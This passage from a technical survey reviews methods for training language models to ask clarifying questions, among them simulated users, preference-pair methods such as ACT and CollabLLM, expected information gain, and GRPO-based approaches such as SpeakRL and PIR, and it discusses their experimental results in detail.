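| Role-playing user, real first message and personality | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 58.1% |
| Recorded human histories | 87.8 | 80.9 | 61.0% | Not tested |

Training an assistant with the simplest role-playing simulated user raised its score with that user by 20 points, but real people showed no preference for it over the untrained assistant (50.6%, 95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, choosing it over the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time and over the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time. The intervals for both rates were entirely above 50%.

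Every trained assistant scored between 87.6 and 88.7 when tested with the role-playing user, so a developer who trained and tested with that simulator would have seen almost no difference between them. When tested with the fine-tuned user, their scores spanned almost ten points. Testing with a second simulator is therefore a low-effort way to detect this kind of failure before involving people.

Using a more capable model, Qwen3-32B, to role-play the user brought no statistically clear gain on WildBench. Fine-tuned user models did improve with size, and the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

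In the human study, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants and picked one, and the conversation continued from their choice. Each assistant therefore often worked from a history that the other had partly written, so the study did not test how well either would have managed a whole conversation. It measured which reply people preferred and did not record whether the assistants asked better clarifying questions.

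The results for the assistant trained on recorded human histories complicate the case for live training. On WildBench, it beat each of the three assistants trained with role-playing users in 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours it, because the benchmark, like its training, asks for one reply to a fixed history and cannot reward a question whose benefit comes later. In full conversations with the two fine-tuned simulators, one of which no assistant had trained with, it scored 80.9 both times. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned user scored 82.5 and 82.8, and the best of the assistants trained with role-playing users scored 80.3 and 76.8.

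Fine-tuned simulators have a version of the problem they are meant to solve. They learn how people replied to the assistants in the logs, but a policy in training may write messages unlike any that those assistants wrote. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation from a real history and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. They add that a policy trained with only one or two turns of lookahead may not learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation.

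## Learning to ask from preference pairs

For a preference pair to teach a model to ask questions, the chosen response must contain a question. Preferring that response usually requires judging the question by its consequences. One way is to simulate the user's reply and see what the model does with it. Another is to calculate how much the reply is expected to narrow the possibilities.

### Playing out every reading of a request

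Zhang and colleagues built their preference pairs from questions people had typed into Google. Several annotators answered each question, and their answers often differed when it had more than one interpretation. The method treats each distinct answer as representing a separate user who had that interpretation in mind.

One model proposes six clarifying questions for a request, and another supplies a direct answer. For each interpretation of the request, a simulated user replies to every question, and a third model answers after each reply. The questions and the direct answer are each scored by the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer.

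Suppose a customer asks what size a jacket is, and could mean a medium on the left rail or a large on the right. Answering "It's a medium" is correct for one of the two jackets, so it scores 0.5. Asking "Left rail or right rail?" scores 1 if the model then answers correctly in both cases. The reply to "Is it a present?" doesn't identify the jacket, so that question also scores 0.5, and the tie goes to the direct answer. A sensible question also loses if the model can't use the reply, so the labels depend partly on the model's ability.

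The tie rule barely discourages asking, because a question is preferred if it helps even slightly more users. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, as in the jacket game, a question would have to raise the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points to be preferred. Scoring against every reading does remove one source of luck, since a guess that suits one customer gets no more credit than a guess that suits the other.

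Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 could be read in several ways. The table shows F1, which here measures the overlap between the answers a system gave its users and the answers those users wanted.

| System | Labels for DPO | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | None (SFT) | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks | None (SFT) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
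| Always asks | Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks | Probability of the right answers after the reply | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks | Share of users with the right answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers | None (SFT) | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers | Share of users with the right answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The three DPO runs in which the model always asks a question used the same candidate questions and differed only in how the experimenters ranked them. Ranking by the final answers beat ranking by the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, even though that reward model was trained on 3.8 million preferences. This is good evidence that looking ahead to the final answers produces better labels.

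The advantage of asking over answering is harder to interpret. On questions with only one reading, Llama-2 scored 25.4 when it answered at once and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help even when a request is unambiguous. But GPT-4, which played the user in the tests, had the right answer when it wrote its reply, and the experimenters rejected only replies that contained the answer itself, so other replies could still have given hints. Training may even have favoured questions that draw out hints, because the simulated user in training also had the answer.

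From the labels, the models learned which question to ask better than when to ask. When the pairs also included direct answers, the trained models asked 56% to 61% of the time, and F1 was 7 to 9 points lower than when they always asked. With Llama-2, asking at random at the same rate gave an F1 of 23.4, close to the trained model's 24.3. The trained model's decisions matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions. It was somewhat better than random at recognising unambiguous questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% accuracy against 55.4%).

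These results date from 2024 and came from models that were small even then. Later researchers extended the idea to longer conversations and to messages sampled during training. However, *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which reviews this method and similar ones, still describes clarifying behaviour as scarce in practice.

### Sampling the contrast during training

A common objection to preference pairs is that they teach only the contrasts their makers foresaw. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), a method developed at Google that allows a direct test of this objection.

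ACT starts from recorded conversations in which each of the assistant's messages either asks a question or gives an answer. Each recorded message becomes the chosen response in a pair, and Gemini Ultra, a larger language model, writes a rejected response that does the opposite. If the assistant asked "Left rail or right rail?", the rejected response might be the answer "It's a medium."

During training, the policy also writes its own message for each recorded history, and a classifier decides whether that message asks or answers. If the policy chose wrongly between the two, its message replaces the rejected response in the pair. If it chose correctly, a simulated user replies and the conversation continues until the policy answers. The whole continuation then becomes the chosen response if the final answer is correct, or the rejected response if it is wrong. So if the policy asks "Which one?"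 and then misunderstands the reply "The blue one," the whole exchange becomes the rejected response, even though asking was right.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B on small samples from PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text. They compared ACT with SFT and with iterative reasoning preference optimisation (IRPO), another form of DPO that samples from the policy. The "ask or answer" score is the average of the F1 scores for the two actions, so the more common action doesn't dominate. The other columns measure the overlap between the model's final answer and the correct one.

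| Conversations | Training | Ask or answer | Final answer | Final answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| 50 | IRPO | 67.7 | 56.7 | 34.4 |
| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| 100 | SFT | 82.3 | 60.3 | 49.9 |
| 100 | IRPO | 84.5 | 55.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | ACT | 86.0 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| 250 | SFT | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| 250 | IRPO | 85.4 | 58.4 | 40.3 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |

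With 50 training conversations, the model trained with ACT was 13.2 points better than the one trained with SFT at deciding when to ask a question, but with 250 the lead shrank to 2.7 points. Its final answers were only 0.6 to 2.4 points better overall. The difference in answers was larger, and persisted more as the training data grew, in conversations where the model had asked something. This suggests that the model mainly learned from ACT how to use the reply.

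To test the objection, Chen and colleagues removed parts of ACT and trained again on 50 conversations:

| Version | Ask or answer | Final answer | Final answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs only | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| Sampled messages, no continuation | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Sampled messages and continuation (full ACT) | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| Full ACT, with actions assigned at random | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |

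The objection is largely right for fixed pairs. Training on them improved the decision to ask by 5.8 points over SFT but made the final answers slightly worse. Sampling the policy's own messages improved the decision by another 6.6 points, and simulating the rest of the conversation improved the answers that followed a question by 7.1 points. Pairs can therefore teach contrasts that nobody wrote in advance, as long as the policy produces its own mistakes during training.

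Someone still has to choose the categories. With two jackets in view, the assistant could say "The left one's a medium and the right one's a large," which answers either customer without asking a question. ACT has only two categories, asking and answering, and Chen and colleagues treat replies that cover several interpretations as a fault called overhedging. Zhang and colleagues, whose method has the same two categories, acknowledge that listing the answers may be best when there are only a few interpretations.

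The categories don't require human labels, at least on PACIFIC. When Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the recorded messages as questions or answers, it agreed with people 98.5% of the time. Training on its labels with 50 conversations gave an "ask or answer" score of 80.1, compared with 82.2 for human labels. But the recorded conversations must already contain good questions in the right places.

The other two tasks show that deciding when to ask and getting the final answer right are separate skills. In AmbigSQL, the model turns vague requests into database queries. After training on 50 conversations, IRPO scored higher than ACT on deciding when to ask (91.0 against 80.7), but its queries returned the right result less often (27.8% against 43.6%). On Abg-CoQA, a reading-comprehension task, ACT trained on 250 conversations gave better final answers than SFT (75.1 against 66.2 on a similarity measure)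 but was no better at deciding when to ask (53.3 against 53.5).

ACT is most useful when data is scarce. On AmbigSQL, ACT with 250 conversations produced the right result 52.3% of the time, while SFT on all 14,000 available examples did so 63.1% of the time.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do without labels for asking and answering. They score any message by how well the conversation goes afterwards. For a message $r$ after history $h$, with a user whose goal is $g$, the multiturn-aware reward is

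$$\mathrm{MR}(r \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[R^*(h, r, f \mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ is a simulated continuation and $R^*$ scores the conversation as a whole:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + I.$$

$S$ is success at the task, $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $I$ is a language model's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.5, and it stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues estimate the average from three simulations of up to two further turns each, with GPT-4o-mini as the user.

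In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other is a question about what the user needs. A language model judge rated the code as more helpful. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question when it included the next two or three turns, because by then the model that asked it had used the user's answer to write a correct function.

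The pipeline uses the scores to build preference pairs one turn at a time. GPT-4o writes several replies to the same conversation history, and the pipeline marks a higher-scoring reply as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. It then adds the chosen reply and the simulated user's response to the history and repeats the process. For each of three tasks, 500 conversations yielded 2,300 to 2,630 turns.

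These labels still depend on luck, because all three continuations have the same goal. If the customer wants the medium jacket, "It's a medium" scores 1 every time, a good question followed by the right answer scores 0.9, and "It's a large" scores −1. Pairing the best reply with the worst would leave out the question. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by scoring each reply against every reading. The problem is smaller in CollabLLM's own tasks, where the model is unlikely to guess a whole document or program correctly.

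Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in four ways. SFT trains the model to imitate the best replies, and offline DPO trains it on the fixed pairs. Online DPO starts from the offline DPO model and uses new pairs from the current policy. PPO starts from the SFT model and uses the scores directly. The table also includes the untrained model with a prompt that encourages it to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | SFT | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO |
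|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| Editing, thousands of tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Editing, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 | 78.0 |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Code, thousands of tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Code, interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
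| Mathematics, accuracy | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics, thousands of tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Mathematics, interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |

Online DPO did better than offline DPO on all nine measures, which fits the evidence from ACT that new samples help. However, online DPO also had more training, and its gains in task quality were small (0.4 to 1.0 points). PPO was best at editing and code but trailed both forms of DPO on mathematics. With 200 mathematics problems, one point is two problems, so the order of the trained models is uncertain.

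Wu and colleagues report 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity than the best baselines. The 18.5% is an average of relative gains. In absolute terms, online DPO beat the prompted model by 1.8 points on editing, 2.0 on code and 4.0 on mathematics. The interactivity gain is partly a result of the design, because the training reward includes interactivity and the judge's rubric gives its top grade to assistants that ask all the relevant questions. The gains almost vanished in Wang and colleagues' reproduction with a newer small model.

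The habit of asking carried over when Wu and colleagues tested the code-trained online DPO model on Abg-CoQA without further training. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model and 15.4% for GPT-4o, but it also did so on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Under the two-jacket payoffs, where a useful question gains 0.9 and a needless one loses 0.1, the extra questions would be worthwhile if more than about 5% of requests were ambiguous. They might not be for a user who finds needless questions more annoying than those payoffs assume.

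Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 participants, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Each worked with the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their finished document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model.

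The prompted model is a useful comparison because it was also meant to ask questions. Participants took 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over." Another participant said CollabLLM had also asked for information they'd already given.

These results are harder to reconcile with the later study by Suh and colleagues. People in that study did the same kinds of writing but showed no preference for an assistant trained, like CollabLLM, with a role-playing simulated user. The two studies used different base models, training algorithms and rewards. Participants also rated whole conversations in the CollabLLM study, whereas those in the later study chose between single replies, a format that could disadvantage clarifying questions.

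### Measuring the information in a question

A developer who knows the possible answers in advance can calculate how much a question should reveal, without simulating the rest of the conversation. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) does this for 20 Questions, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify the item another player has in mind.

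The measure is expected information gain. It starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. When $n$ candidates are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 n$, so eight candidates have three bits. A question that leaves $a$ candidates after "yes" and $b$ after "no" has an expected gain of

$$\mathrm{EIG} = \log_2 n - \left(\frac{a}{n}\log_2 a + \frac{b}{n}\log_2 b\right), \qquad a + b = n,$$

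where an empty group contributes zero. If a question splits eight candidates four and four, two bits of uncertainty remain whatever the reply, and the gain is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. If it picks out one candidate from the other seven, the gain is

$$3 - \left(\frac{1}{8}\times 0 + \frac{7}{8}\times 2.807\right) \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

The lopsided question could end the game at once, but seven times in eight it leaves seven candidates.

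Mazzaccara and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat for every role in training. It generated the questions and predicted how each of the eight candidates would answer them, which determined how each question split the candidates. The team collected 55,000 pairs for DPO, each with a chosen question whose information gain was exactly 1 bit and a rejected one whose gain was less than 0.8 bits.

This threshold makes the contrasts coarser than they might seem. A question that splits eight candidates into two and six gains 0.81 bits. So does one that separates one candidate from the other three after an even split has left four. Neither question ever appears on the rejected side, so the rejected questions must either single out one of eight candidates or rule out nothing.

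The tests used new sets of eight candidates, with 90 games per set and GPT-3.5 Turbo answering the questions. The question counts and gains cover only successful games.

| Candidates | Training | Games won | Questions per win | Average gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items, familiar categories | None | 56.7% | 7.1 | 0.34 |
| New items, familiar categories | SFT on even splits | 46.6% | 4.6 | 0.41 |
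| New items, familiar categories | DPO | 68.9% | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| New categories of things | None | 51.1% | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| New categories of things | SFT on even splits | 42.2% | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| New categories of things | DPO | 61.1% | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Celebrities | None | 71.1% | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| Celebrities | SFT on even splits | 46.7% | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| Celebrities | DPO | 72.2% | 5.1 | 0.47 |

DPO reduced the number of questions per win by about two on every set. SFT on games containing only ideal questions also shortened the games, but the model won fewer of them. In this experiment, training on bad questions paired with good ones worked better than imitating good ones alone.

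Part of the improvement came from asking better questions after a "no." In a game where half the candidates were birds and half were mammals, the untrained model asked whether the target was a bird, received a "no," and then asked whether it was a mammal, which the first answer had already settled. Across the games with familiar categories, 74.1% of the untrained model's questions after a "no" yielded no new information, compared with 61.6% for the DPO-trained model.

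On a harder set of 29 games with 29 candidates each, DPO raised the number of wins from five (17.2%) to nine (31.0%), but the average gain per question fell slightly.

Researchers still use the measure, with refinements. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues, who built the MT-InfoSeek benchmark, scored models' questions in 20 Questions by expected information gain divided by the remaining uncertainty. A question expected to gain one bit therefore scores 1/3 when eight equally likely candidates remain and 1 when two remain.

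The question with the highest immediate gain may not be the best first question in a series. Halving the candidates works well if an even split is always available, but a model may not find a natural question that divides every remaining group evenly. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures this effect in an animal-guessing game. GPT-5 proposed four questions from each sampled position, and the experimenters simulated eight continuations for each question. In the first few turns, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over two to five questions in only 20% to 40% of cases. A random pick from the four would match about 25% of the time. After eight to ten turns, the match rate rose to 60% to 70%.

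Looking only one step ahead did moderately worse. Choosing the opening question by its immediate gain left about 20.3 candidates after three questions, while choosing it by its estimated gain over three questions left 18.0. Preference pairs built from immediate gain, like those of Mazzaccara and colleagues, would therefore sometimes label the wrong question as preferred, especially early in a game.

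Information gain also doesn't depend on what the user needs the information for. If the last two jackets are both mediums, asking which one the customer means gains a full bit but can't change the answer about size. A policy trained on this measure alone would still be rewarded for asking rather than stopping.

### Pairs that teach when to stop

Preference pairs can also teach a model when to stop, if some of the rejected examples stop at the wrong time. *ICR* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2025) builds such pairs for conversational search, where a system has to turn a vague message into a query that makes sense on its own. The model generates a clarifying question, answers it from the earlier conversation, rewrites the query, and repeats.

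In one example, a user who has been discussing the television show *Property Brothers* asks, "Does he have any other siblings?" The model generates an internal question about who "he" is and rewrites the query with the name Drew. After another question, it adds that Drew is one of the Property Brothers, and the passage with the answer appears at rank 77 in the search results. After a third question, it uses the full name, Drew Scott, and the passage rises to rank 7.

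DPO-CRP (direct preference optimisation for the clarification-rewriting process) trains on pairs of such sequences. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the chosen sequences, and the pipeline kept only the steps that improved the search results. The rejected sequences are altered copies that add a question that brings no improvement, stop at a random earlier point, or merge two questions into one step.

The first two kinds assign credit precisely to the choice between stopping and continuing. The chosen and rejected sequences are identical until one of them ends, so everything before that point cancels in the DPO loss. In the equivalent chosen conversation for the four-jacket game, the model would ask about the rail, ask which end, and answer. In one rejected copy it would go on to ask about the colour, and in another it would guess after the first question.

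Cao and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that change topic. They scored searches by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the right passage. The full system scored 42.1 out of 100, compared with 39.4 without preference training. The score fell to 41.2 without the examples that had an extra question, and to 40.9 without those that stopped early. With preference training, the share of sequences in which every step improved the search rose from 60.4% to 64.2%.

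These differences are modest, and they measure search quality rather than the number of unnecessary questions. Still, they suggest that training needs separate examples of stopping too early and asking too much.

No user answers these questions, so a needless one wastes nobody's time and does harm only when it adds noise to the query. Cao and colleagues could also check every further question against the search results. This check isn't possible with a log of a real conversation that ends with an answer, because nobody knows what the next question would have revealed.

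## Learning to ask from group-relative rewards

A preference pair can contain a question that the policy would never generate, because a person or a stronger model can write the chosen reply. GRPO in its usual form trains only on replies sampled from the current policy, so it can make an occasional question more common but cannot reinforce one that never appears.

### The policy must already ask sometimes

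An untrained model may ask very few useful questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of shopping conversations with lists of products, and their only instruction was to respond to the customer. Across 960 conversations, their software classed 368 of the model's first replies as questions. Of these, 234 were offers to add something to the cart or help with something else, and six asked which product the customer meant. If the model asked which product the customer meant in six of every 960 attempts, a group of four attempts would contain at least one such question about 2.5% of the time.

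After SFT on only 150 conversations, the same model asked in almost all the cases that needed a question and in few others (an F1 of 0.973). However, it found the right product in only 33% of the cases that needed two or more questions. SFT on about 11,000 conversations raised that share to 71%, and adding 18,600 synthetic ones raised it to 88%. A few examples may therefore be enough to make a model ask some questions that GRPO can then reinforce, but the model needs many more to learn to ask several in sequence.

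A model can learn an action that is rare at the start of training if the reward includes a bonus for it. *SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a shopping agent that can search a catalogue, inspect products, look up the customer's long-term preferences, ask questions and make recommendations. The untrained model looked up preferences only 0.02 times per session, so roughly 15% of groups of eight sessions would have included a lookup. The reward included a bonus for lookups but not for clarifying questions, and after training the agent averaged 0.86 lookups per session.

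The opposite problem arises when a policy rarely answers. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained models to play 20 Questions. The models readily asked about the hidden item's properties but seldom guessed what it was, which left few correct guesses to reinforce. Hartmann and colleagues therefore rewarded only the outcome for the first 20 of 40 training epochs, then introduced a reward for informative questions.

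### Rewarding the question itself

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gets the first questions by prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to think about what might be missing, decide whether it needs to ask, and put any question between special markers. GRPO then reinforces the better replies in each group of eight.

The reward has two parts. The model earns up to 1 for using the markers correctly, with partial credit if it marks its reasoning but asks nothing. For the second part, Claude Sonnet 4 gives 1 for a good question and 0 for a poor one or none, based on whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from the conversation, and helps with the task. There is no reward for finishing the task and no penalty for asking questions.

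This design favours asking even when there is nothing to find out. When only one jacket is in view, "Which jacket do you mean?" still gets full credit for format, even if the judge considers it a poor question, while "It's a medium" gets partial credit for format and nothing from the judge. Acikgoz and colleagues present the reward as a way to balance asking with acting, but acknowledge that it does not penalise unnecessary questions and that a policy could exploit this.

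The training data came from MultiWOZ 2.4, a collection of conversations about booking restaurants, hotels and transport. Claude created 25,000 variations with ambiguous requests. According to the dataset description, GRPO trained on single messages within these conversations, which would not require a live user. However, a diagram caption describes multi-turn rollouts.

In the tests, Claude played a user with a hidden goal for up to 20 turns, and a language model judged whether the agent had met every requirement. The table gives averages over five runs.

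| Model | Tasks completed | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 25.63% ± 1.24 | 8.12 |
| SFT | 28.78% ± 1.15 | 7.32 |
| DPO | 45.73% ± 3.23 | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.17% ± 1.25 | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.08% ± 1.99 | 6.28 |

SpeakRL completed 20.54 percentage points more tasks than the prompted model (the abstract gives 20.14) and used 2.30 fewer turns. It therefore did not simply keep asking questions, though Acikgoz and colleagues do not report how many of its questions were unnecessary. Its lead over DPO is only 0.44 points, well within the variation between runs. The experiment gives good evidence that training on clarification helped, but little evidence that the training needed group-relative rewards.

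The results may also depend on the setting. Training and testing both used the training portion of MultiWOZ. Claude wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and played the test user, so the policy may have learned to ask in a way that suits Claude.

### Rewarding questions that lead to a right answer

*Reasoning While Asking* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) introduces proactive interactive reasoning (PIR), which teaches a model to interrupt its reasoning to consult the user. PIR starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and rewards a question only if the final answer is correct.

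The first stage creates examples for SFT. DeepSeek-R1 solves a problem, and a program measures the model's uncertainty about the words in each sentence of its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then inserts a question and a simulated reply at the most uncertain points. The user may not be able to help at these points, because a model can be uncertain about a step of algebra even when the request is complete.

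The second stage uses GRPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the user. For a right answer, the reward is

$$R = S\left(1 + H\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}\right)$$

if the model asked $n$ questions, and $S$ if it asked none. A wrong answer earns zero. Here $S$ is a fixed base score, $N$ is the maximum number of turns (five in the experiments), and $H$ is a language model's rating of the questions' helpfulness from 0 to 1. With $S = 1$ and $H = 1$, a right answer earns 2 after one question, 1.75 after two, and only 1 after none.

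Chen and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to answer clear requests directly. But asking one question never lowers the reward for a correct answer, and it raises the reward whenever the judge rates the question as at all helpful. The formula could therefore favour a polite request for confirmation even when only one jacket is in view. It does penalise further questions, because the bonus shrinks with each one.

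This tendency also appears on Abg-CoQA, the reading-comprehension task. PIR asked for clarification on 49.5% of ambiguous questions and 29.5% of clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. PIR's rates are close to those of the preference-trained CollabLLM, so both families have produced models that ask more often without becoming very selective.

The main tests covered mathematics, programming and document editing. The "self-play" version of PIR had no outside user. It apparently wrote the user's replies itself, which it could do because its SFT examples included user replies.

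| Model | Mathematics, accuracy | Code, pass rate | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted to ask | 22.90 | 19.70 | 7.10 |
| CollabLLM | 16.20 | 10.20 | 28.00 |
| Reasoning model before training | 15.20 | 9.10 | 34.92 |
| After SFT, with user | 9.70 | 9.10 | 24.75 |
| After GRPO, self-play | 20.80 | 10.90 | 41.05 |
| After GRPO, with user | 32.70 | 22.90 | 41.36 |

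SFT taught the model to ask questions but made it worse at mathematics and editing. GRPO then raised its scores on both above their level before SFT. On mathematics and code, the model scored 12 points higher when trained and tested with a user than with self-play, so the user's replies seem to have helped. On editing, the user added only 0.31 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

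The comparison with CollabLLM on editing is also uneven. Chen and colleagues averaged CollabLLM's score over the conversation, including its early drafts, but scored PIR on its final document alone. PIR's reported lead of 13.36 points on this task is therefore weak evidence for the value of asking.

The questioning bonus improved accuracy on mathematics, which fell from 32.7% to 27.5% without it and to 25.1% when the only bonus was for asking few questions. Replacing the simulated user with GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy to 34.0%.

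A more capable simulated user may help by supplying knowledge as well as by explaining the request. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model scored 19.8% before training. PIR scored 25.6% with the usual simulated user and 45.5% when GPT-4o-mini played the user. Trivia questions seldom depend on anything that only the person asking would know, and GPT-4o-mini scored 81.4% by itself. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini gave PIR facts or hints, which a real person asking a trivia question usually can't do.

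Chen and colleagues also collected about 500 blind judgements from eight members of their research group on mathematics problems with a missing fact. Participants preferred PIR 52.5% of the time and the original reasoning model 19.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. This is some evidence that the training carries over to people. But every problem was missing a fact, so the study could not show whether PIR would annoy people with needless questions.

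### Rewarding information and the outcome together

A judge's opinion of a question can be replaced by a calculation when the possible answers are easy to list. In the 20 Questions experiment, Hartmann and colleagues combined the expected information gain of the next question with the results of that question and the two after it. They call the method amortised sequential information gathering (ASIG). Its reward is

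$$R = \mathrm{EIG}_1 + \frac{r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3}{2.71}.$$

$\mathrm{EIG}_1$ is the information gain of the first question in bits, and $r_t$ is 5 for naming the hidden item, which ends the game, and −1 for any other question or guess. The divisor is the sum of the weights, so that looking further ahead doesn't make the outcome part larger.

Suppose eight items are equally likely. One policy halves the set twice and then guesses between the last two items. Another makes three guesses straight away. The outcome part of the reward averages −0.10 for the first policy and −0.13 for the second, so it hardly distinguishes them. The information part distinguishes them more clearly, because an even split gains almost twice as much information as a guess at one item.

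The actual game provides no list of candidates, so the program has to estimate the gain. The questioner proposes items that fit the answers so far and predicts the answer to the new question for each one. This makes the reward easy to extend to new categories, but its accuracy depends on the questioner's proposals and predictions. If the questioner proposes no birds, for example, its estimate of how well a question about wings divides the animals will be wrong.

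Hartmann and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 1,000 items, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answering the questions. They tested the models on animals and plants, which were not among the training categories. The baselines were the same models without this training and BED-LLM, a method that calculates the information gain of up to 15 candidate questions at each turn without changing the model's weights.

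At 7B, ASIG more than doubled the untrained model's success rate. At 14B, it raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG beat BED-LLM on animals at both sizes but not on plants, and ran 25 to 36 times faster because it did no extra calculation during the game.

Hartmann and colleagues did not test the two parts of the reward separately, so the experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from rewarding information. The 7B model also began to guess specific items earlier, which the first half of training encouraged without any reward for information. The 14B model hardly changed how often it guessed, and it improved much less. Some of the 7B model's gain may therefore come from learning when to stop asking about properties and guess.

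Skill at dividing a set of animals does not seem to transfer automatically to medical interviews, where the gains were small. On MediQ, where a model questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the 14B model's from 54.1% to 54.2%. The rate of committing to wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 33.4% for the 7B model but rose slightly for the 14B model.

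### GRPO after near-perfect imitation

The starting models for SpeakRL, PIR and ASIG had much room to improve. Khebour and Krishnaswamy instead tested what GRPO adds when the policy has already learned from almost ideal examples.

The conversations come from SIMMC 2.1, a dataset of shopping dialogues set in realistic shop scenes. The policy receives the conversation and a list of products the customer might mean, with each product's brand, price, size, customer rating and position, but not its colour or pattern. At each turn the policy can ask about one of 11 attributes or name a product, and it can ask at most three questions in total. The payoffs and the scripted customer are the same as in the jacket game.

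An oracle, a program given the correct product, determines how many questions each case needs. It repeatedly queries the attribute that best divides the remaining products until only one is left. Of the 2,483 test cases, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, and 184 need two. The other 48 need three or more, or cannot be resolved.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate the oracle on 29,635 real and synthetic cases. They then trained this model with GRPO for one pass through 11,035 real cases, with four rollouts per case. For comparison, they trained models with ArCHer, which uses a critic that scores whole messages, and with their own method, BACE. They ran each reinforcement learning method with five random seeds.

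A policy is "right and on time" in the table if it names the correct product after exactly as many questions as the oracle asks.

| Policy | Average reward | Right and on time, two questions | Right and on time, three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told only to respond | 0.486 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation (SFT) | 0.938 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
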